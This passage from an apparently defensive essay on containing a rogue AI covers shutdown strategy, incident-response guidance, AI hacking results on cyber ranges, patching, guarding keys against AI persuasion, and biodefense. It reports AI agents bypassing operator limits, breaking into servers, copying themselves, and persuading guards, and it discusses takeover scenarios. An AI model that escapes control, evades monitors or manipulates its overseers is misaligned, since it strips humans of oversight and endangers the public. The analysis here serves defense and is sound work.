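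Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralization, which removes the threat for good. Containment targets what an AI needs: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. If defenders restore these before they have neutralized the system, it can start again from a dormant copy on a forgotten device. A stored copy uses almost no electricity and needs no connection, so a search for every copy would probably fail. Defenders could instead focus on machines powerful enough to run one.

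The most drastic measures could kill people who depend on electricity for medical treatment and leave others without food or medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, drug supplies and backup power before any emergency. Doing so reduces C in the decision rule given earlier, so officials could justify a shutdown at a lower probability and order it sooner. The same investments would also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, which makes them easier to defend politically than a pause in AI development.

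The American agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) have begun to write guidance for the earliest stage. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

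The practices cover near misses as well as what the agencies call control incidents, in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that bypass the operator's limits. Laboratories should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unobserved. Laboratories should also assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, and should build and rehearse ways to stop agents quickly.

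Once an incident begins, laboratories should follow a shutdown policy they wrote beforehand. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the policy should also cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. Laboratories should keep the weights and the computing environment for investigators, and check that monitors, network limits and shutdown tools work before they restart any agent. OpenAI's hasty restart of its cyber tests in July 2026 shows the need for these checks.

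Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices neglect the organizations agents attack and the credentials agents use. The first objection is slightly overstated, since the practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outside reports. But he is right that guidance for laboratories leaves a hospital or a small software company without a plan of its own. Only the organization that issued a stolen credential can cancel it, and that organization is often the victim. The practices are also voluntary, and because they concentrate on training and testing, they offer little help once a copy is running on machines the laboratory does not own.

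### One data center or thousands of machines

How well each measure works depends mostly on how far the system has spread. The first case in the table is a rogue AI confined to one known data center, and the second is one with copies on thousands of machines in many countries.

| Measure | One data center | Thousands of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Protects outside targets but leaves the model running | Helps only with credentials that defenders have found |
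| Close cloud accounts | Enough if the system rents its machines there | Stops many copies if providers act together |
| Cut the site's network | Prevents escape, so it should come first | Too many sites to cut individually |
| Switch off the servers | Ends the incident if no copy has left | Needs thousands of owners to cooperate |
| Cut the power | Works once backup supplies run out | Would mean blackouts in many countries |
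| Shut down the internet | Unnecessary | Slows spread and coordination but leaves copies running |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unnecessary | Uncertain effect and catastrophic damage |

If the system is running in only one data center, defenders should cut the outside connections before they do anything the system could notice, then turn off the chips and keep the disks. If they cut the power first, backup generators may keep the system running for days, during which it could copy itself elsewhere. The technical problem is manageable when the operator cooperates, so the likely causes of failure are delay, disagreement and a copy that escaped before the shutdown. If the data center is in a country that refuses to act, other countries can only turn to diplomacy, threats or sabotage.

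With thousands of machines, shutting them down is a race against copying. Suppose that each copy becomes R copies in a week, and that defenders then remove a share f of them. The number of copies falls only if

f > 1 − 1/R

If copies double every week, defenders must remove more than half of them every week for the number to fall. If copies grow tenfold each week, defenders must remove more than 90%. Identity checks on cloud customers, controls on payments and repairs to weak servers all slow this growth, so defenders can remove a smaller share. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for vaccines. As with a disease, defenders don't have to find every copy on the first day.

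A single strike leaves less room for error. If defenders try to switch off 1,000 copies at once and each attempt works 99% of the time, about ten copies survive. The chance of stopping all of them is about 0.004%. At one doubling a week, ten copies would be back to 1,000 in less than seven weeks. Defenders would have to keep removing copies long after the first strike, which would have revealed to the system how they found it.

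Other countries matter for the same reason. If 5% of the machines are in places where the authorities will not or cannot help, a perfect operation everywhere else still leaves 50 copies out of 1,000. This would not neutralize the system, but with 5% of its former compute and λ at 0.5, its research would run at about 22% of its previous speed while the large laboratories continued at theirs. Incomplete containment could therefore stop a rogue AI from overtaking everyone, if defenders kept it short of chips. The surviving copies could still attack poorly protected targets.

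## Securing computer systems and the people who control them

Hardening is meant to leave the surviving copies of a rogue AI with as few easy targets as possible. Better software stops an attacker from getting into a computer system through a software flaw, but not from stealing an authorized user's password or talking that user into helping.

### The race to repair a flaw

To repair a software flaw everywhere, somebody must find it, the developer must write a patch, and everyone who runs the software must install the patch. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, but doesn't have to wait for other people to act.

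Suppose finding a flaw takes either side 60 days, writing a patch or an exploit takes another 30, and the average machine gets the patch 140 days after its release. The attacker is ready on day 90, and the average machine is patched on day 230. If AI makes finding and writing ten times faster for both sides, those dates become day 9 and day 149. The average machine is patched about a third sooner, but the attacker still has 140 days to exploit the flaw.

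AI speeds up the installation of updates less, because most of the delay isn't caused by programming. Some machines run a factory or a hospital ward and can't go offline for an update. Many organizations also want to be sure an update won't break something they rely on.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, built a more realistic model from studies of real patches and exploits. They found that developers had 78% of patches ready before the flaw became public. Installation was much slower, and for a typical flaw it took about 100 days for half of the machines to get the patch. The share still without it t days after its release is roughly

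e^(−t/144)

For flaws that become public before a patch exists, they also estimated the share of machines that attackers could break into because an exploit exists and the machine is unpatched. The average share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. The table, calculated with their formulas, shows the effect of faster work at each stage.

| What changes | Machines open to attack on day 100 |
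|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both happen instantly | 50% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 10% |
| All three | 3% |

Instant exploits do more harm than instant patches do good, because developers already write most patches fairly quickly. Installing patches faster makes by far the largest difference, and it still helps when exploits appear immediately. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from the Georgetown University center where Lohn and Jackson worked, adds that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%.

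The inputs come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the advice that follows from them still applies. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If machines got a patch after one day on average, fewer than 0.1% would still lack it after a week. The NCSC also wants organizations to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly.

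### What AI models can break into

The NCSC's advice followed a year in which AI models became much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The tests were too easy to show by how much, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

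These tasks each test a narrow skill, so AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Both networks were weakly protected, and nobody was defending them.

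AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password. It has to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

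GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, which may be the time of one fast run. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

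The range was easier than it should have been. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was there to respond to alarms, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do, and the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

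The price is the most worrying figure for defenders. At $168 a run, an attacker could target 1,000 companies for $168,000, so a small company can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Security teams would also have to respond quickly. Hugging Face may have taken as long as two and a half days to notice and shut out the agents that broke into its servers in July 2026, and a 15-hour attack would have been over by then.

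### Giving defenders the tools first

AI developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before anyone else. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in tests by the security company XBOW, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. The larger improvement with source code favors defenders, because software developers always have the code of their own programs and attackers often don't.

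The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months. It found a smaller gap in later tests, which ran up to February 2026. Suppose the participants found every flaw and released every patch on the first day. At the installation speed in Lohn and Jackson's model, 43% of machines would still lack a given patch after four months, 28% after six and 12% after ten. If installation were five times as fast, only 0.2% would lack it after six months.

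Early access can also make people who install patches slowly less safe. Once a patch is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI makes that comparison faster. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI will favor defenders in the long run, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach machines slowly. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that one AI's discovery can protect everyone who uses the same software, so sharing discoveries would help.

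### Whether defenders can find every flaw

Buterin is more optimistic about the final outcome. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But if such tools are openly available, he expects developers to run them on every new version of a program and fix what they find before release. Slow patching would then matter much less, because there would be few patches to install. He acknowledges that the mainstream view among cybersecurity experts is less optimistic.

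He supports it by citing falling bug rates per 1,000 lines of code in programs written with the best security techniques. This is weak evidence, since the figures come from a survey he had an AI tool compile. A large program can also have many flaws even at a low rate. At one flaw per 100,000 lines, a program of 10 million lines has 100 flaws.

Lohn and Jackson's model of discovery shows what Buterin's prediction depends on. The number of new flaws found in week t of a search is

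C · t^(−α)

where C is the rate at the start and α (alpha) describes how quickly flaws become harder to find. If α is above 1, the search eventually runs dry. If it is below 1, new flaws keep turning up for as long as anyone looks.

A simple automated method that feeds a program random inputs has an α of 2 to 4, and a crowd of human researchers has about 0.4. Under Lohn and Jackson's estimates, the automated method finds about 43 flaws in the first year after the opening week, and almost none after that. The human crowd finds about 97 in the first year and about 420 in ten years. A hypothetical AI with an α of 0.04 finds about 270 in the first year and 2,500 in ten. Better tools would therefore leave everyone with more and more patches to install, and Lohn and Jackson warn that very creative bug finders might do more harm than good.

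But any program has a finite number of flaws, so the formula must eventually fail. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes today's searches as sparse samples from a huge supply of flaws, whereas a dense search would find nearly all of them. Buterin's prediction therefore seems plausible for small programs that do one important job, but much less plausible for a web browser or a hospital's whole network. He expects companies to use some of the gains to write more code rather than safer code, except where security is critical.

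### Proving that a program is correct

For critical programs, Buterin also relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

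The programmer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, such as "no user can read another user's files". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a program called a proof checker checks each step. The checker rejects false proofs, so defenders don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. They still have to trust the checker, but it is small enough for people to examine closely.

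Few programs have been proved correct, mainly because the proofs take so much labor. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that labor.

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. If the specification for a bank's software requires only that transfers never create or destroy money, a program that lets anyone empty anyone else's account would satisfy it. In 2017, researchers broke the standard encryption for Wi-Fi networks even though others had proved an important part of it secure. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the moment when a device installs its key. Buterin expects some bugs to remain, partly because human intentions are complicated and hard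 to write down exactly. He thinks this matters less for simple requirements, such as keeping an attacker from taking full control of a life-support system.

Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, read secrets from correct programs by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions come next. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them, and cites IRIS, a project to make hardware easier to inspect. Old systems may be the hardest to verify. Many have no specification and no one who remembers how they work, so their owners would have to replace them.

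### Safeguards against a superintelligence

Even perfect software might not stop an attacker far more intelligent than its designers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a RAND report on defenses based on limits no intelligence can remove, such as those of physics and computation. They hypothesize that such defenses might block, slow or expose an attack, but don't claim that perfect defense is possible.

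Encryption can protect data even from a superintelligence. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^51 years to go through them all. A superintelligence might discover a mathematical shortcut, but none exists for a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the result could equally well be any message of that length. The sender and receiver have to exchange the key in advance, keep it secret and never use it twice.

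Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply this to an AI called AIvan that wants to read a message from Alice to Bob. If AIvan can find encryption keys stored on computers, they move the keys offline. They add Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio signals, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad. Each step slows AIvan down and makes detection more likely.

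An air gap protects a computer by keeping it disconnected from all networks. Where some connection is necessary, defenders can make it very slow. This helps keep a large model from getting out but does little to protect a short secret, because even at 1,000 bits per second a 100-bit password would get through in a tenth of a second.

Critics object that ordinary people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose computers had no internet connection, and probably arrived on a USB drive. A Faraday cage doesn't stop somebody from carrying data out of the room. Encryption is no use if somebody gives away the password, and in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used working credentials that somebody had exposed online.

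These cases show that the weak point is usually a person or a routine, which a cleverer attacker would exploit better. Nobody broke a one-time pad in any of them, so the mathematics still holds. Critics also doubt there would be enough time, because engineers would have to reexamine each safeguard as the AI improved. Defenders would also have to protect a huge number of weapons, water systems and vehicles, most of which are useless if sealed in a room. The approach looks most realistic for a few things that rarely need a connection, such as the keys that authorize a weapon or the backup copy of a hospital's records.

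### Requiring several people to agree

To counter manipulation, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve an important action. Persuasion is uncertain, so an attacker that must persuade everyone will probably fail with someone. If each person gives in 10% of the time, two people will both give in only 1% of the time. As with layers of defense, this assumes that they decide independently.

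The decisions of the people who control a computer system would be less independent if they all heard the same story. Suppose one story in ten is very convincing and persuades each person 55% of the time, while the others persuade each person 5% of the time. Each person still gives in 10% of the time on average, but the chance that they all give in is much higher than if their decisions were independent.

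| People who must all agree | Chance of success if they are independent | Chance if all hear the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

When people hear the same story and two of them have agreed, the third agrees more than half the time. Adding approvers from the same team who read the same briefing therefore helps much less than it seems. It would be better to choose people from different organizations, let each check the facts through a separate source, and keep them from learning how the others voted.

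They should also report suspicious requests. If an attacker can try 100 different stories on three people, the chance that at least one story works is about 10% if the people are independent, and over 80% if they hear the same story each time. But if each failed attempt has a 50% chance of being reported, and the first report ends the attack, the attacker's total chance falls to 0.2% if the people are independent and 3.3% if they are not, however many stories it has prepared.

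Secret sharing can enforce such a rule mathematically. It splits a key into, say, five pieces so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing about it. A sick colleague can't block an urgent decision, but an attacker can approach all five key holders and needs to persuade only three. If each independently gives in 10% of the time, the attacker succeeds 0.9% of the time, about nine times as often as when three particular people must be persuaded.

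### How persuasive AI is

The 10% in these examples is a guess, and it may be too low for an AI that persuades better than any person. The simplest attack on people is phishing, a message that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link. Lohn and Jackson estimate an attacker's chance of getting at least one click before anyone raises the alarm as

(1 − (1 − c)^N) · (1 − a)^N

where N is the number of messages, c the chance that one gets a click and a the chance that one sets off an alarm. With ordinary phishing, c is 3%, and the attacker does best with 26 messages, which succeed 28% of the time. If AI wrote each message as well as a human who had studied the victim, c would be 30%, and nine messages would succeed 84% of the time. Software that recognized a quarter of these messages would bring the figure back to 28%, though Lohn and Jackson think they may be too optimistic about that detection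 rate.

Protecting a key is a different problem when an AI can try to persuade its holder over a long conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

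| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

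The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

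This suggests that an easy precaution is to limit any AI that talks to people guarding something important to short messages, written slowly. The guards would still face an opponent as persuasive as a champion debater. Time for reflection should also help. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Most decisions can't wait months, though, and the experiments don't show how much of the effect would fade overnight.

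Nobody in these experiments had a duty to refuse. Shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points is also very different from getting an official to break a rule and risk prison. The closest test of that is an old role-play in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, tried to talk someone into letting him out. He won some games and lost others, so persuasion can defeat a guard determined to say no, but not reliably. He kept the conversations secret, and a superintelligence might do much better.

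### An AI that checks what people hear

Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest and warns them about deception. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less intelligent. Early versions exist, such as Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin would also like people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single system can shape what everyone believes.

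The persuasion study gives the idea some support. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, or one every 23 seconds at the median length, far too many for a person to look up. Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims with software that extracted them and searched the web for evidence, so an assistant could in principle do the same during the conversation. They didn't test whether such warnings would make people harder to persuade. A checker would also miss a one-sided argument built entirely from true claims.

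Getting such an assistant to everyone would take years. Buterin thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Those AIs would be of little help if they were built on the same model as the AI trying to persuade their users, or if that AI had found a way to influence them.

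## Protecting against biological and physical attack

A rogue AI could also harm people directly, with disease or machines, or cut off their power and water. Defenders need most of their filters, respirators and transformers before an attack starts, because this equipment has to be manufactured and delivered, whereas software repairs can be sent over the internet.

### Why engineered disease gets the most attention

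People who write about a sudden defeat by AI discuss engineered disease more than any other weapon, mainly because a disease spreads by itself, whereas an attacker with drones needs more drones to reach more people. A disease can also spread before anyone has symptoms, and it leaves power plants and data centers intact. Even a natural disease can do enormous damage. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

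A pandemic that defeated humanity would have to be far worse than any in history. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people, but European kingdoms survived it. This may be why the attack in *AI 2027* doesn't rely on disease alone. Kokotajlo concedes that a real attack might look more like a messy war than a clean strike. He still considers the outlook grim once a company and its government trust a deceptive superintelligence.

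A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, so defenders can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection.

### Cleaning the air

Filters trap airborne particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes so they can't infect anyone. Both methods work against microbes nobody has identified yet. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the upper part of a room or put them inside air ducts. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that appears to be safe within exposure limits, so they can shine on a whole room while people are in it.

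Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room v times an hour, and cleaning has the same effect as k more air changes. The amount of virus that lingers in the air then falls by a factor of

(v + k) / v

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC removed 98.4% of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber, the equivalent of 184 extra air changes an hour. The two figures are consistent if the chamber already had three air changes an hour.

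Effects in real buildings have been much smaller. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or continue as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. After adjustment the difference was 8%, which could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 36% reduction to a 33% increase, so these filters almost certainly did not cut infections by three quarters.

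One explanation is that airflow was weak, because residents would not have accepted more noise and cold air. On the quiet setting, a bedroom filter cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour, or about 1.5 air changes an hour in a 40-cubic-meter room. Another explanation is that residents caught most infections by touch or at close range, before the air reached a filter. If a quarter of transmission happens that way, even perfect air cleaning can't reduce the total more than fourfold.

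Ultraviolet light did about as well in four Australian care homes. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that alternated periods with the lamps on and off. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, which could again be due to chance. An analysis of the whole 110 weeks found a statistically significant 12% reduction, but the researchers added that analysis after planning the trial. They put lamps only in common areas.

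The most impressive result comes from the study with the weakest design. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a Danish care home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms. A second home, which also had lamps in the bedrooms, had only 31% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not assign homes at random and tested each treatment in only one home, and the more successful home also cleaned its common rooms more often than most. Kristensen and colleagues warn of bias, and their listed affiliations include the company that made the lamps.

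Evidence on air purifiers in schools is mixed. In a trial of 200 classrooms, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* found no overall drop in viruses, and *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms* (2026) found no measurable benefit for attendance. But *The effect of air purifiers in schools* (2026) reports that purifiers reduced absences by 17%, at about €6.90 per day of absence avoided. Purifiers also remove pollution, so absences may have fallen for that reason rather than because children caught fewer infections.

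Estimates for air cleaning across a whole society are more optimistic. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates a 68% reduction, or about threefold, for a measles-like disease. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, which summarizes research by the charity Founders Pledge, gives a range of 30–75% for germicidal ultraviolet light. *Risk mitigation of shared room ventilation and filtration on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* associates each extra air change per hour in shared hospital rooms with 12% lower odds of infection. If that pattern continued, it would take about 11 extra air changes per hour to cut the odds fourfold.

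The trials probably understate the benefit of cleaning the air everywhere. A care home resident can still catch flu from a nurse infected on the bus, and small reductions in transmission compound along a chain of infections. If each infected person passes the disease to 9% fewer people, the tenth generation of cases is 61% smaller. A French trial, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, should give clearer evidence because staff and residents couldn't tell which of its 848 devices were emitting ultraviolet light. It was due to finish in April 2026.

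Air filters are affordable. Hay and colleagues calculate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, or £154 million across all of England's care homes. Only five of the 91 homes in their trial already had filters. *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the lamps would be highly cost-effective in Switzerland and Germany, but its model of transmission still needs testing in real buildings. *Lighting The Way* (Pandora Report, 2025) lists uncertain regulation and the lack of standard safety and performance guidelines among the obstacles to using the lamps in hospitals.

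### Finding infections sooner

Rapid tests reduce transmission because people who learn they are infected can stay away from others. In a trial with 20 Toronto care homes, desktop machines gave results in about 35 minutes instead of the usual three to seven days, according to CTV News' *Rapid on-site testing at LTC homes could prevent 8000 ER visits*. Giroux (2026), in *On-site rapid testing leads to decrease in emergency department visits*, reports that homes with the machines sent fewer residents to emergency departments. This shows that quick results help with care, but not how much they reduce transmission.

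The effect on transmission depends on how many people isolate and how early. If a share u of infected people isolate, and each would otherwise have caused a share w of their infections after that point, the transmission that remains is

1 − u · w

To reduce transmission threefold, isolation has to prevent two thirds of infections (u · w = 2/3). For example, 82% of infected people could isolate early enough to prevent 82% of the infections they would otherwise cause. Ordinary tests can't achieve that for a disease that spreads before symptoms, because people don't yet know they should take one. Buterin therefore wants passive tests, which would detect an infection within hours without anyone asking for a test.

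A standard PCR test detects genetic sequences that its designers already know. Sequencing can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or indoor air, including that of a virus nobody was looking for. Buterin argues that with enough sequencing, a biological weapon could hardly spread around the world undetected. But a new virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a lot of material to find it early. If cases double every three days, a system that detects a disease when 0.1% of a city is infected gives officials ten more days to act than one that detects it at 1%.

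### Masks, vaccines and DNA orders

Respirators are the simplest protection once an alarm has gone off. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator lets through at most a tenth of the particles in the air. Reusable models last for years and work against any airborne germ. Governments could store enough for the people who run power stations, water systems, food supply and hospitals. But people take respirators off to eat and sleep, and they have to know when to put them on.

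Vaccines protect people without changing how they live, but they arrive later than other measures. In 2020, companies designed Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, then needed almost eleven months to test one and get it approved. AI would help most with the design, which was already fast. International health organizations have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days in the next pandemic. If cases doubled every three days, that would allow 33 doublings, enough to go from one case to everyone in the world. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to a month, cases would grow only tenfold in those 100 days.

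Companies that make DNA to order can aim to prevent a biological attack altogether by comparing each request with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers improved the software, but some designs still got through. Screening also can't stop a rogue AI that controls a laboratory able to make DNA.

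### Multiplying the defenses

Buterin combines several of these measures in a rough calculation. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, that people could reduce it threefold if they learned of an infection immediately and isolated, and that boosting the immune defenses of the airways could reduce it 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold. For a disease about as contagious as measles, the reproduction number would fall from 15 to 0.83, and the disease would die out. The margin is thin, because some estimates for measles go as high as 18, which the same measures would reduce only to 1.

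The calculation also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere. Suppose that only a share a of transmission would happen where all three are working, and that the rest happens where none of them are. The reproduction number is then

15 · [(1 − a) + a/18]

The table also shows a disease with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the original Covid virus.

| Share of transmission covered | Starting from 15 | Starting from 3 |
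|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.2 |

Covering 71% of transmission with these measures would stop the less contagious disease, but the more contagious one requires almost 99%. If a quarter of transmission happens at home and no home has any of the measures, the more contagious disease's reproduction number can't fall below 4.4, so it would keep spreading.

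This model assumes that the three measures work independently, that people mix evenly, that nobody is immune at the start and that nobody becomes more careful during the outbreak. It also assumes that the measures are all in the same places, although tests and immune boosters would follow people while filters stay in buildings. If each measure instead covered a random half of transmission, the reproduction number would fall to 5.2 rather than 7.9, but stopping the disease would still require about 97% coverage. The share of floor area covered can also differ from the share of transmission covered. *Blueprint final report* models far-UVC in half the area of schools, workplaces and leisure sites, and compares placing the lamps at random with putting them in the riskiest places first. Starting with the riskiest places should cover more than half of the transmission at those sites.

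Buterin's fourfold figure for cleaner air is at the top of Founders Pledge's range. With the 68% reduction, the reproduction number would be 1.07 even at full coverage, so the disease would still spread. With the 9% reduction from the Australian care homes, it would be 3. Nobody has measured the effect of the other two interventions across a whole population.

Partial coverage can still slow an outbreak. Suppose an outbreak starts from one case and each generation of infections takes 12 days, as with measles. Without protection, the disease would be infecting a million people per generation after about 60 days. Half coverage would delay that to 80 days, and 90% coverage to about 200 days, which leaves enough time for a vaccine that takes 100 days. All these times would be shorter if an attacker released the disease in many cities at once.

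### Mirror life, small drones and unexpected attacks

Buterin concedes that his argument doesn't cover mirror life. The molecules of living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and a mirror organism would use the opposite form. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to create any. Nobody has made one yet. Filters would still catch mirror bacteria, but can't protect crops or livestock outdoors.

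He also leaves out mosquito-sized killer drones, which *AI 2027* predicts will appear from 2029. Most insect-sized robots in today's laboratories get their power through a cable, and a tiny battery stores little energy for a long flight. Screens and sealed rooms would stop some of the drones, but many buildings lack them.

Buterin answers that neither drones nor mirror life could produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. That seems reasonable for drones, which people can detect and destroy. It is less convincing for mirror life, because a slow disaster could still be fatal if nobody could reverse it.

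Like Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Abram Demski expected a superintelligence to find an attack that nobody had prepared for. He added that if the best AIs formed a coalition against people, the defensive technologies would come from those AIs, which could withhold them or build them badly. Kokotajlo made the same point about Buterin's most futuristic idea, a wearable device that prints and injects a treatment for any infection.

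Some defenses work without anyone having to guess the attacker's plan. A respirator works against germs that nobody imagined, and a food reserve helps no matter what has stopped deliveries. Filters and respirators already exist, and a person with a particle counter can check them without trusting an AI. Still, as Demski points out, no list of defenses can prove that people are safe.

### Power, water, weapons and robots

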